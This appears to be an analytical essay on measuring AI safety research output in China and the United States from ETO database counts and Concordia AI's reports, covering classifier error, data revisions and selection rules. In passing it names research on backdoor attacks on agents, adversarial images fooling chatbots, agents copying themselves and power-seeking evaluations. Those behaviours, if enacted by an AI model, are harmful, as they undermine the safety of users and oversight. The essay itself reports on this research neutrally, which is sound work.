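When a professor moves to another country, their earlier papers still count for the country they left. Some authors list more than one organisation, so a paper by one person with posts in Beijing and Boston would count once for China and once for the United States, even though it involved no collaboration.

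It also isn't clear whether the Chinese total includes Hong Kong's universities. ETO uses "country" for any place with its own international country code, which Hong Kong has, but notes that such territories may or may not appear separately in its data.

### What classifier errors do to the China-to-US ratio

Precision and recall give a rough way to correct a count:

true safety articles = selected articles × precision ÷ recall

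The Emerging Technology Observatory credits the United States with 11,829 safety articles. At 73.1% precision, about 8,647 of them are actually about safety. If these are 79.8% of all the American safety articles in the database, the true number is about 10,836. Applying the same rates to China reduces its count from 6,772 to about 6,203. Both figures fall by 8%, so the China-to-US ratio stays at 0.57.

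The ratio changes if the classifier is more accurate for one country than for the other. In the next table, the American figures stay the same and only the Chinese ones vary.

| Assumed accuracy for Chinese articles | Corrected Chinese total | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for American articles | 6,203 | 0.57 |
| Recall 10 points lower | 7,092 | 0.65 |
| Precision 10 points lower | 5,355 | 0.49 |
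| Both 10 points lower | 6,122 | 0.56 |
| Precision 10 points higher, recall 10 points lower | 8,062 | 0.74 |
| Precision 10 points lower, recall 10 points higher | 4,759 | 0.44 |

The ratio barely changes if the classifier is less accurate on Chinese articles, because the articles it wrongly includes roughly offset the ones it misses. The ratio shifts more if the classifier's errors on one country's papers are mostly wrong inclusions or mostly misses.

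None of these cases brings China's count close to the American one. For the counts to be equal with precision unchanged, recall for Chinese articles would have to fall to about 46%. Even if every Chinese article the classifier selected were about AI safety, it would have to miss 38% of the Chinese articles that are. Classifier error could easily change the ratio by a tenth, but it's unlikely to account for the whole American lead.

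The American lead could also be larger than the counts show, because the classifier is less precise when safety articles are rarer. They made up about 31% of the labelled test articles, but ETO puts them at only 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones. China also has far more AI articles of other kinds for the classifier to select by mistake.

If the classifier wrongly selected 0.5% of the AI articles that aren't about safety in each country, the American count would include about 1,240 wrong articles and the Chinese count about 2,270. These would make up a tenth of the American count and a third of the Chinese one, and the Chinese-to-American ratio among the correct articles would be 0.43. So "equal error rates" leave the ratio unchanged only if the phrase means equal precision and recall. An equal chance of wrongly selecting each article that isn't about safety raises the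 Chinese count relative to the American one.

The assumption probably reduces the Chinese count too much. A classifier is much more likely to mislabel a paper on a neighbouring topic as safety research than one on predicting crop yields, and a lot of Chinese AI research is on topics as unrelated to safety as crop yields. But ETO hasn't published accuracy figures by country, so the size of the effect is unknown.

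Outsiders could test whether the safety classifier is equally accurate for American and Chinese articles. The complete database is private, but the Emerging Technology Observatory publishes the classifiers' results for the works in OpenAlex that have them. Someone could draw 300 American and 300 Chinese articles with the safety label, hide the authors' affiliations and check the articles by hand. That would measure the difference in precision to within about seven percentage points. Measuring recall would take much more work, because the checker would have to find the few safety papers among the many articles without the label.

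### The missing Chinese-language papers

CSET, ETO's parent centre, used to cover Chinese publications much better. CSET's *Counting AI Research* describes how it deliberately included China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a Chinese academic database. CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly publications that appear in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). Since the AI classifier reads only English, researchers also searched for Chinese key phrases, as CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* explains.

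The Emerging Technology Observatory says in its documentation that Chinese-language publication data has become difficult to get "due to Chinese policies". This is consistent with restrictions introduced in 2023. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) records that a Chinese regulator imposed new oversight requirements in March 2023, and that CNKI suspended foreign downloads of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics from 1 April. In *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, CSET confirms that it received notice of changes to its access that March. The same page cites a Wall Street Journal report that American think-tank studies, including CSET's, had helped prompt the restrictions.

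ETO mainly describes journal articles as missing, but these are not among the four suspended categories. The joint statement attributes separate limits on part of CNKI's journal collection to copyright. Chinese policy is a credible explanation for the gap, but it may not be the only one.

Calling the remaining papers "English-language" is also slightly misleading, because a paper written in Chinese counts if it has an English abstract and appears in one of ETO's five sources. Schoeberl and colleagues, whose data still included CNKI, found about 2.5 million AI papers with a keyword search. About 26% had a title or abstract in Chinese, but 96% had one in English. At most about 4%, or roughly 100,000 papers, would therefore have failed ETO's language rule. Losing CNKI probably removed far more Chinese work than the rule does. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence*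 (2026), which republishes CSET's counts, also lists the missing Chinese journals as a limitation separate from language.

Restoring the missing papers could only add to China's safety count, so the true ratio could be well above 0.57. The difference depends on how many of the missing papers are about safety, which nobody has measured.

Closing the gap of 5,057 safety articles would take roughly 340,000 missing Chinese AI papers over six years, if 1.5% of them are about safety, as in the papers ETO has. The keyword search found about 650,000 AI papers with Chinese text over a period about twice as long, and some of those are still in ETO's sources. China could close the gap only if most of that literature were missing, or if safety were a more common subject in Chinese-language journals than in Chinese researchers' English papers. Both are possible, but there isn't evidence for either.

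China's safety intensity is even less certain, because the missing papers would also increase its total of AI papers. If fewer than 1.5% of the missing papers are about safety, adding them would raise China's safety count but lower its intensity.

The counts also omit unpublished research. ETO cannot tell how much military and commercial work never appears in open sources, so it is unclear whether the omission lowers the Chinese or the Western count more.

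### Using the count to rank countries

The Emerging Technology Observatory warns against deciding from papers alone which country is ahead, because a country's position also depends on turning research into products, deploying them, and building organisations that can use and govern them well. It also warns against drawing definitive conclusions about China's overall research output. A ratio of 0.57 is therefore evidence about English-language papers, and a claim that America leads China in making AI safe would need other kinds of evidence.

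Even a claim limited to published research can depend on the method. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* compares its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) for highly cited machine-learning papers from 2018 to 2022. CSET found that the United States had produced more of them, while ASPI found that China had. CSET used its merged database, a classifier and full counting, while ASPI used a single commercial database, a keyword search and fractional counting. To identify highly cited papers, CSET compared papers within whole subject fields, and ASPI compared them only within the technologies it was studying.

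## Judging the trend since 2018 from successive editions

The China-to-US ratio of 0.57 combines six years of data, so it can't show whether China is catching up. China has been gaining on the United States, and the growth rates within ETO's latest edition are better evidence of this than a comparison with earlier editions. The American share of safety research falls by about half in two editions, but much of that fall comes from changes to ETO's data.

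### The three editions

The Emerging Technology Observatory published its first summary in April 2024 and its second in April 2025, and in 2026 it moved its online table to the current range of years. Each edition covers six years, starting one year later than the previous edition.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (estimate) |
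| United States, share of all articles | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| China, share of all articles | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Europe, share of all articles | 19% | 18% | not given |
| China-to-US ratio, all articles | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| United States, share of top-cited papers | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| China, share of top-cited papers | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Europe, share of top-cited papers | 15% | 17% | not given |
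| China-to-US ratio, top-cited papers | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

China's share stayed at 12%, but its article count rose because the total grew. The shares imply about 3,600 Chinese articles in the first edition and 5,400 in the second, and ETO lists 6,772 in the third, an overall increase of 88%. The American figures are about 12,000, 13,500 and 11,829. The ratio of Chinese to American articles therefore nearly doubles, because the Chinese count grows while the American count ends slightly below its starting point.

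The European figures give a first hint of a problem. Between the first two editions, China's ratio to the United States rose by a third, but its ratio to Europe rose only from 0.63 to 0.67. A surge in Chinese output alone would have raised both ratios by about the same proportion, so something also changed in the American figures.

### An implausibly fast American decline

Consecutive editions share five of their six years. For the second edition, ETO dropped 2017 and added 2023. If the records for 2018 to 2022 had stayed the same, the entire change in the American share between the first and second editions would have to come from 2017 and 2023.

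DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives the first edition's total for 2017 as around 1,800 articles. If 40% of those were American, that would be about 720 articles.

- All articles in 2023: 45,000 − 30,000 + 1,800 = 16,800
- American articles in 2023: 13,500 − 12,000 + 720 = 2,220
- American share in 2023: 2,220 ÷ 16,800 = 13%

The American share would have had to drop from an average of 40% to 13% in a single year, or to at most 20% after allowing for ETO's rounding. For top-cited papers, the same calculation gives a drop from 58% to about 20%. National shares of a research field don't change that quickly, so ETO's records for the years both editions cover must have changed.

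The drop in the American total between the second and third editions is even harder to explain as a real change in output. The total fell by nearly 1,700 articles when ETO dropped 2018 from the count and added 2024. If the underlying records had stayed the same, American researchers must have published nearly 1,700 more safety articles in 2018 than in 2024. Yet ETO's latest figures show American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

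The rankings of organisations also changed more than one new year of papers could explain. In the second edition, the Emerging Technology Observatory ranked Google first worldwide for safety articles and Tsinghua fifth, with American institutions filling the rest of the top ten. In its current table, Google is seventh, Tsinghua is second, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which was not in the earlier top ten, is third.

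### What changed in the data

The Emerging Technology Observatory's software adds new records to its database every week, and the observatory keeps adding articles for past years as well as the current one.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for AI as a whole give some idea of how much counts can change between editions. In May 2024, it counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. By December 2024, the count in its *Research Almanac* was 1,340,744 for the same years, about 12% more, and reported growth over the period had risen from 121% to 132%. Because the period had already ended, these increases came from changes in the count, not from new publications.

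A similar revision would explain part of the jump in the safety total. If the first edition's total of 30,000 articles and its 2017 count of 1,800 had both also grown by 12%, that would leave about 13,400 articles for 2023 instead of 16,800. ETO reported "an especially big jump in 2023". Some of that jump is probably real, but some may come from records for earlier years that were added late.

Late additions would not by themselves cut the American share by a quarter, though. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists only new subjects in its log of major changes between April 2024 and April 2025, which does little to explain the drop. But ETO later announced that it had paused updates to many of its tools around late 2024 and early 2025 while it changed the database's sources. The second edition came out just after that. My best guess is that a change in sources or affiliations during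 this work caused the drop, but ETO hasn't confirmed one.

The cause of the next drop is better documented. In October 2025 ETO introduced its new system for identifying authors' organisations, which corrected some affiliations and lowered some counts. It also removed Web of Science, Clarivate's commercial database, and with it lost roughly 7% of its publications. ETO checked this loss and found that it was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on aggregate figures. An even 7% loss would reduce the American total of 13,500 articles by only about 950, but the total fell by nearly 1,700 when it should have risen. Corrected affiliations are therefore the likelier explanation for most of the fall.

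### The "couple percentage points"

ETO's comment on the change is puzzling. In the second summary, it wrote that among top-cited papers American authors had "dropped a couple percentage points relative to European authors", and that the difference might not be meaningful. But the published American figure had fallen 14 points, from 58% to 44%, and the European figure had risen two, so the gap had narrowed by 16 points.

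The writer may have been thinking of Europe's two-point rise. Or ETO may have compared the new figures with a recalculated version of the old ones. In December 2024 the Almanac still covered 2017–2022, but with revised data, so anyone who looked up that period for the new summary would have found different numbers from those ETO had published the previous April. If the revisions had already lowered the American top-cited share for 2017–2022 to, say, 46%, "a couple percentage points" would be about right.

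The second explanation fits better with the arithmetic above, since one new year can't have produced a 14-point fall. It would also mean that nearly all of the fall came from revision. ETO hasn't explained the remark, and it could be a mistake. Either way, the remark doesn't justify treating a 14-point difference as noise.

### Growth within the latest edition

Growth rates within one edition avoid most of these problems, because ETO calculates both the first and the last year from the same version of its data. From 2019 to 2024, Chinese output of safety articles grew by 365% and American output by 66%. China therefore published 4.65 times as many in 2024 as in 2019, and the United States 1.66 times as many. The China-to-US ratio in 2024 was thus 2.8 times its 2019 level, regardless of the counts in the years between.

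Finding the actual yearly numbers does need one. The simplest is that each country's output grew by the same percentage every year. The yearly growth factor *r* is then the fifth root of the overall growth factor, and

articles in 2019 = six-year total × (*r* − 1) ÷ (*r*⁶ − 1)

For China, *r* is the fifth root of 4.65, or about 1.36. The formula gives about 460 articles in 2019, and multiplying that by 4.65 gives about 2,130 in 2024. For the United States, *r* is about 1.107, which gives about 1,510 articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024.

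| Year | China (estimate) | United States (estimate) | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 460 | 1,510 | 0.30 |
| 2020 | 620 | 1,670 | 0.37 |
| 2021 | 850 | 1,850 | 0.46 |
| 2022 | 1,150 | 2,040 | 0.56 |
| 2023 | 1,570 | 2,260 | 0.69 |
| 2024 | 2,130 | 2,500 | 0.85 |

So the 0.57 for the whole window is an average of very different years, and China was probably much closer to the United States by the end of it. If both countries had continued at the same rates for another year, China would have moved slightly ahead in 2025, with about 2,890 articles to 2,770. That is only an extrapolation, as ETO's table has no 2025 data yet.

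These are estimates, not yearly counts from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). The Almanac's line charts of each country's output over time are the better source for a particular year's figure. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* has downloadable yearly counts by country for AI as a whole and several of its subfields.

The method can be tested on the first edition, because its totals for the first and last years are known. With 30,000 articles and 315% growth overall, steady growth gives about 2,190 articles in 2017 and 9,080 in 2022. DailyAI reports around 1,800 and over 7,000, and 315% growth from 1,800 would be about 7,470. The method's estimates were about a fifth too high for both years, because more articles were published in the middle years than steady growth implies.

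The ratio stays the same if the estimates for China and the United States are both a fifth too high, but it changes if the two countries' output grew along differently shaped paths. In the next table, the American estimate for 2024 stays at 2,500 while the Chinese path varies. Every Chinese path has the same six-year total and 365% growth.

| Path of Chinese output | China in 2024 | China-to-US ratio in 2024 |
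|---|---|---|
| Steady percentage growth, but a fifth too high as in the test | 1,750 | 0.70 |
| The same number of extra articles each year | 1,860 | 0.74 |
| Steady percentage growth | 2,130 | 0.85 |
| 20% a year until 2022, then about 64% a year | 2,450 | 0.98 |

A ratio anywhere from 0.7 to 1 is believable for 2024. The last path is plausible, given the jump ETO reported for the whole field in 2023. The figures support the claim that China was close behind the United States in 2024, but they don't show how close.

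### Growth in other countries

The United States grew more slowly than every other country in ETO's top ten.

| Country | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles in 2019 (estimate) | Articles in 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,481% | 65 | 1,020 |
| China | 365% | 460 | 2,130 |
| Australia | 177% | 110 | 310 |
| Italy | 176% | 100 | 270 |
| Germany | 139% | 270 | 640 |
| Canada | 137% | 150 | 370 |
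| Japan | 130% | 100 | 230 |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 270 | 590 |
| France | 109% | 130 | 270 |
| United States | 66% | 1,510 | 2,500 |

India's 1,481% growth can mislead because it started from a small base. It amounts to roughly 960 more articles a year, slightly fewer than the United States added by growing 66%. The growth still affects the ranking, because India probably published more safety articles than Germany or Britain in 2024, although it is behind both in the six-year totals.

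The estimates for seven Western countries (the United States, Germany, Britain, Canada, Australia, France and Italy) add up to about 2,540 articles in 2019 and 4,950 in 2024. China's output rose from 18% of that total to 43%. The total counts joint papers between these countries more than once, so the true percentages are a little higher. China is still much further from matching the group than from matching the United States alone.

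Research on autonomy, such as self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines, has shifted toward China about as much as safety research has. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that it grew 268% in China and 28% in the United States over the same years, so the China-to-US ratio rose 2.9-fold, compared with 2.8-fold in safety. An explanation specific to safety, such as a new Chinese safety policy, would also have to account for the change in autonomy. General growth in Chinese AI research is a simpler explanation for at least part of both shifts.

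Country growth measured within a single edition may be too low, because recent articles may lack country data more often than older ones. The estimates for the ten countries together grow by about 160%, while ETO reported 312% growth for the whole field in the previous edition. The periods covered differ by a year, which may explain part of the gap. If missing country data affects American articles more than Chinese ones, perhaps because more of them are preprints, the real American growth was above 66%.

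Only a very large error could account for all of China's gain. For American output to have grown as fast as China's, the United States would need to have published about 7,000 articles in 2024, not the 2,500 counted. About 4,500 American articles from that year would have to have no country recorded, with no similar gap in 2019 or in the Chinese data.

### How much of the rising ratio is real

The yearly estimates can also be used to approximate what the earlier editions would have reported with today's data. The totals below come from extending the same growth rates back to 2017 and adding up each six-year window.

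| Window | Chinese articles: published / rebuilt | American articles: published / rebuilt | Ratio: published / rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 3,600 / 3,660 | 12,000 / 9,660 | 0.30 / 0.38 |
| 2018–2023 | 5,400 / 4,980 | 13,500 / 10,690 | 0.40 / 0.47 |
| 2019–2024 | 6,772 / 6,772 | 11,829 / 11,829 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

By this method, the ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.57, compared with 0.30 to 0.57 in the published editions. Roughly two-thirds of the published rise is real growth, and the rest comes from revisions. The rebuilt Chinese figures are close to the published ones, but the American figures are about a fifth lower, which again suggests that the revisions mainly affected American articles.

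This rough calculation applies the later growth rates to 2017 and 2018, but the first edition's totals suggest that the field grew faster in its early years. If American output did too, there were fewer American articles in 2017 and 2018 than the table assumes. The rebuilt ratio for the first window would then be higher and the real rise smaller, unless early Chinese growth was also faster.

In ETO's figures for AI as a whole, China's share was 25% in both the first edition and the current one, while the American share fell from 18% to 14%. The ratio of the Chinese share to the American share rose from 1.39 to 1.76, or by 27%, compared with about 90% in safety. Revisions that affected all AI research equally can't explain that difference. The rebuilt figures suggest that it arose partly because China really has been catching up faster in safety than in AI generally, and partly because the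 revisions reduced the count of American safety articles unusually sharply.

### Reading a trend

Comparing years within one edition is more reliable than comparing across editions. ETO replaces the Almanac's figures when it updates them, so anyone tracking the trend needs to keep a dated copy of the page. When only two editions are available, subtracting one from the other, as above, quickly tests whether the new year could have caused the change. An absurd figure for that year means the data have changed.

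Ratios between countries are a better guide to the trend than global shares. China gained on the United States in top-cited papers across the three editions, even though its global share of them fell from 20% to 16%. A revision that mainly affects one of the two countries can still distort the ratio, so a sudden jump in it needs checking.

ETO's rule of thumb is that counts for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. It published both of its written summaries less than a year and a half after the end of the last year they covered, so the count for that year may be too low in each. ETO's downloadable yearly counts mark each year as complete or incomplete, so readers can check the final year before including it in a trend.

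Our World in Data's charts of ETO's figures for all AI research give a sense of the delay. *Number of articles* (2025) stopped at 2022 after its April 2025 update, the same month ETO published safety figures for 2023. The chart reached 2023 in October 2025, and the April 2026 version runs to 2024.

The revision of the AI totals during 2024 suggests how much late records can matter. It raised growth between 2017 and 2022 from 121% to 132%, so the count for 2022 must have increased about 5% more than the count for 2017. If the safety counts for 2024 also rose by 5%, Chinese growth would go from 365% to 388% and American growth from 66% to 74%, but the ratio of the Chinese count to the American count would stay the same. If only the Chinese count rose, the estimated ratio for 2024 would go from 0.85 to 0.89. Late records are a bigger problem for claims that research has slowed, because an incomplete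 final year can look like a slowdown.

For data after 2024, readers have to use other sources, such as Concordia AI's monthly figures for Chinese frontier safety papers, which have no Western comparison.

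## Reading a count of Chinese papers alone: Concordia AI's reports

Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers runs to April 2026, sixteen months after ETO's data ends. By this count, Chinese researchers released about 6 papers a month on frontier AI safety in mid-2023 and 57 in April 2026. No Western count uses the same rule, so the figures show how fast Chinese research has grown but not whether it has grown faster than research elsewhere.

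### The organisation and its reports

The count is part of a series of Concordia AI reports, with editions from October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and 14 July 2026. The latest edition came with an interactive website. The reports cover much more than papers. The six subjects of the 2024 edition are technical research, domestic governance, international governance, industry practice, expert views and public opinion.

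Many readers of Concordia AI's reports are Western. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, gave the first edition to other guests at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the organisation briefed Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution on it. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks. The paper count is one of the few numbers relevant to the second question.

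Concordia AI also has a view on that question. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Tse argues against the claim that America needn't bother with safety because China doesn't, and a rising count of Chinese safety papers helps his case. The organisation also works with some of the laboratories whose papers it counts. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Tse, list a risk-management framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. This is a good reason to check the list of papers as well as the total, though it doesn't show that anyone has inflated the count. Concordia AI put the list for the 2024 edition in an online database, so readers can check it.

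### How a paper gets in

According to the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's staff collected preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" and studied the safety of frontier models. Frontier models mostly meant large general-purpose models, plus AI models for scientific research.

Concordia AI left out work on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), its data or the buildings that house it, because the organization classes those topics as security. It also left out work on lethal autonomous weapons, to limit the count to non-military risks. It included work on attacks that make a frontier model misbehave and on the misuse of such models for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons.

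Staff then sorted the papers by research direction, using a scheme based on the work of the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The examples in the table come from the same edition.

| Direction | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do, and making their actions good for society | A Fudan University method for aligning AI agents with social norms |
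| Robustness | Withstanding outside interference | Backdoor attacks on shopping and tool-using agents, from Peking University and WeChat AI |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes | A test of chemical misuse, from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China |
| Monitoring: evaluations | Detecting dangerous capabilities as they emerge | Tianjin University's OpenEval, which tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" |
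| Monitoring: interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | A Peking University study that read a language model's belief states from its internal activity |
| Monitoring: other | Trojans, calibration and similar topics | – |

The research directions overlap. Trojans and backdoors are much the same thing, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, but trojans are classified under monitoring and the backdoor attacks in the table under robustness. A paper that both finds such a trigger and shows how to exploit it could fit either direction.

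### One paper through the rule

In one paper from the 2024 edition, a Tsinghua University group called TSAIL and the company RealAI tested whether doctored images could fool Google's Bard chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Both are large general-purpose models, so the paper meets the frontier requirement even though they are American. The topic overlaps with security, but Concordia AI explicitly includes such attacks in its scope. The paper also comes from a Chinese university and a Chinese company, so it counts under robustness.

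If the same team had attacked a small image classifier, Concordia AI would exclude the paper, although ETO's broad definition would include it. Concordia AI would also exclude a study of how to steal GPT-4V's weights, as security research. If only one of eight authors worked at Tsinghua and the other seven worked in America, ETO would still credit China with a whole paper. Concordia AI's staff would have to decide whether one author in eight is a substantial contribution. The 2024 edition gives no threshold and refers readers to a guide in the database for the full method.

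Applying the frontier requirement to biology papers can take a lot of judgement. Concordia AI's chart of its scope includes AI models used for bioengineering but excludes AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a low-risk narrow system. Whether a paper on a protein model meets the requirement therefore depends on how much harm whoever classifies it thinks the model could do.

Deciding what counts as Chinese also takes judgement. Concordia AI leaves ByteDance's US-based researchers off its map but keeps ByteDance's Responsible AI team on its list of key research groups, alongside Microsoft Research Asia. It therefore defines Chinese research a little more broadly than a strict rule based on location or ownership alone would.

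### What expert selection gains and costs

A person can open a paper and check which model the researchers used. That detail may be missing from the abstract, which is all ETO's staff had when they labelled articles for their classifier. A person can also find the authors' organisations on the first page, so a preprint with no country in the databases can still be counted. Someone who follows the field will recognise a paper on agents copying themselves as safety research, even if nobody used that phrase when ETO wrote its rules in 2023. The results also come out sooner, with the April 2026 figure appearing that July.

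A count that relies on readers to choose papers is harder to repeat than one that uses a classifier. ETO can run its classifier again on the same articles and get the same answer, and it publishes the classifier's precision and recall. The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* includes neither figure, nor any test of whether two readers would choose the same papers. Outsiders can estimate precision by checking the published list for papers that don't belong. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the papers Concordia AI missed.

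Recall matters most if it changes over time, and searches tend to get better with practice. Suppose, for illustration, that staff found 60% of the qualifying papers in 2023 and 90% in 2026 because they had more people or better search tools. The count rose more than ninefold, but the true monthly output would have risen only a bit more than sixfold, from 10 to about 63.

There is a cheap way to check. Two people compile lists for the same month without consulting each other, and the overlap gives an estimate of how many papers exist:

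estimated total = papers on list A × papers on list B ÷ papers on both lists

If one person finds 50 papers, another finds 48, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, and the first person's recall is about 83%. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimated total is too low when both searchers miss the same obscure papers, which is likely here, so it's better read as a minimum.

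### The monthly figures

*The State of AI Safety in China* gives the first two figures in the next table. The other two are from the 2026 edition, as reported by EconoTimes.

| Period | Papers a month | Type of figure | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months from about April 2023 | 6 | Average | May 2024 |
| The following six months | Nearly 15 | Average | May 2024 |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | One month | July 2026 |
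| April 2026 | 57 | One month | July 2026 |

The two averages imply a set of about 130 papers over thirteen months, far fewer than the thousands of Chinese articles in ETO's count. The 2025 edition gives an average for the months between May 2024 and June 2025.

Press accounts of the newest figures are easy to misread. The EconoTimes article opens with China's frontier safety research reaching 57 papers in April 2026. That is the output of a single month, though the wording sounds like a running total. A column in Jewish World Review correctly puts the rise from June 2025 to April 2026 at roughly 60% (from 36 papers to 57, or 58%). But it describes these as papers "published in the country", while Concordia AI counts papers by who wrote them, not where they appeared.

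A bigger danger is comparing single months with averages. An average of nearly 15 papers could come from six months with, hypothetically, 8, 12, 22, 10, 14 and 22 papers. The 36 papers of June 2025 are about two and a half times the average, but four and a half times the lowest of those months and only 64% more than the highest. Comparing one month at each end can therefore give very different growth rates, depending on which months are chosen.

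Chance alone makes single-month counts unreliable. If papers appear at random, a month with an expected 36 papers will usually have between about 24 and 48. Allowing for chance in both months, the rise from 36 to 57 is compatible with an underlying increase of anywhere from about 4% to 140%. The earlier rise, from 6 papers a month to nearly 15, is more reliable despite the smaller numbers because the comparison pools thirteen months. It is compatible with an underlying increase by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.6, so output almost certainly grew a lot between 2023 and early 2024.

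The timing of papers isn't random either, because researchers often post preprints around conference deadlines. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, usually takes submissions in May, so June may be a busier month than April, in which case the published growth of 58% is too low. But "around 36" is an odd way to give a count of whole papers, so someone may have rounded it or read it off a smoothed trend. Smoothing would make these problems less serious. Comparing the same months in two successive years, using Concordia AI's monthly data if available, would give a more reliable growth rate.

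### Whether the rule changed between editions

The two averages in the 2024 edition are comparable because they come from one dataset with one counting rule. The two figures in the 2026 edition are probably comparable too. Comparing the 2024 edition's figure of nearly 15 with the 2026 edition's figure of around 36 is riskier, because EconoTimes gives the later counts without the counting rule.

The growth rate provides a rough test of whether a looser rule raised the count. From June 2025 to April 2026, output rose by about 4.7% a month. At that rate, the nearly 15 papers a month in early 2024, the middle of the earlier six-month period, would have grown to about 32 by June 2025. The published figure is around 36, and a difference of four is well within chance. So there's no sign of the sudden jump that a much looser rule would cause. The test assumes steady growth and can't detect a rule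 that loosened gradually.

A fixed rule can still let in more papers each year. If Concordia AI still sets its threshold at GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nearly every language model that researchers now use is above it, including small ones that run on a single machine. A laboratory that publishes ten robustness papers every year might have used a model above the threshold in two of them in 2022 and in nine in 2026. Concordia AI's count for that laboratory would rise from two to nine, although the laboratory did no more safety research.

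If Concordia AI has instead moved the line to keep up with the newest models, the count would leave out work it once included, and the growth figures would be too low. The 2024 edition can be read either way, because its definition refers to cutting-edge models, which implies a moving line, but its chart names particular models, which implies a fixed one.

I suspect the switch to large models explains a good part of the growth since 2023. The growth still means that more Chinese researchers are studying the systems people worry about most, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese researchers as a whole have turned towards safety.

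### The research groups

Concordia AI also lists key Chinese research groups, and its rule for choosing them changed between editions. The October 2023 edition listed 13 groups. For the 2024 edition, staff defined the last two or three names on each paper as "anchor authors", since these are usually the senior researchers guiding the work. They listed a group if at least one of its members was an anchor author on three or more of the frontier safety papers.

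Five groups from the first list dropped out because they had too few recent papers. Concordia AI merged two Tsinghua groups into one because Professor Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both. With four new groups added, the total fell from 13 to 11. This fall does not mean that the field shrank, because Concordia AI had set a stricter test and the number of papers was rising fast.

Under this test, a laboratory with six safety papers doesn't qualify if three professors each guide two of them, but a laboratory with three papers qualifies if the same professor guides them all. Because each paper has two or three anchor authors, the same three papers could also put three different groups on the list. The number of key groups therefore partly reflects how concentrated the work is under particular professors, and is a poor measure of how many places do safety research.

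The list had grown to 28 groups by the 2026 edition, according to EconoTimes. Chinese researchers produce 36 to 57 papers a month, or roughly 550 a year, about four times as many as in the thirteen months behind the 2024 list. If the threshold is still three papers, that growth explains much of the increase in groups, because far more professors will reach three even if no new kind of laboratory has entered the field.

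Universities host 20 of the 28 groups (71%). In 2024 they hosted at least seven of 11, so the share has hardly changed. EconoTimes links this concentration in universities to Nick Corvino's argument in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China's funding structure and nonprofit rules favour work inside established institutions. Independent researchers have few full-time posts and, in Corvino's words, "basically no money".

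Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authors roughly one paper in ten. If that share holds for recent months, it co-authors about four to six papers a month, close to the monthly total that Concordia AI counted for all of China in mid-2023. As with full counting, many of the same papers can also be credited to other institutions.

Concordia AI also tried to assess quality in the 2024 edition. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had a best-paper award or nomination from a leading conference or a place on a Stanford list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. Six groups met the first criterion and seven met the second, so five met both. Concordia AI calls these "incomplete and lagging metrics". The awards and citations can also be for work on any subject, so they show that well-regarded researchers have taken up safety, not that their safety papers are good.

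### The changing topics

Alignment was the largest research direction in the 2024 edition, and interpretability was one of the smallest. *The State of AI Safety in China* acknowledges that interpretability's count is low partly because much of that research uses models too small to qualify. Concordia AI's chart therefore doesn't show that Chinese researchers neglect interpretability, since the count may exclude much of their work on it.

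The topics within each research direction had changed since 2023. Alignment papers had mostly been about improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. By 2024 they also covered groups of interacting agents and which values a model should follow. Peking University's Yang Yaodong worked on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Several groups studied unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The American nonprofit Center for AI Safety included a ByteDance paper on unlearning in its list of the best safety papers of 2023. Evaluations had concentrated on toxic language, bias and forbidden content, but some now tested for power-seeking or for help with chemical and biological misuse.

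Later evidence comes mostly from the papers that Concordia AI selects for its newsletter. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) highlights work on superalignment, the problem of aligning systems that are more capable than people. *AI Safety in China #23*, from late 2025, features papers on making protein models safe and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves. *AI Safety in China #24* includes tests of how far models can help with cyberattacks. In one set of these tests, a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards. The count may omit evaluations like this if the think tank publishes them as reports rather than papers.

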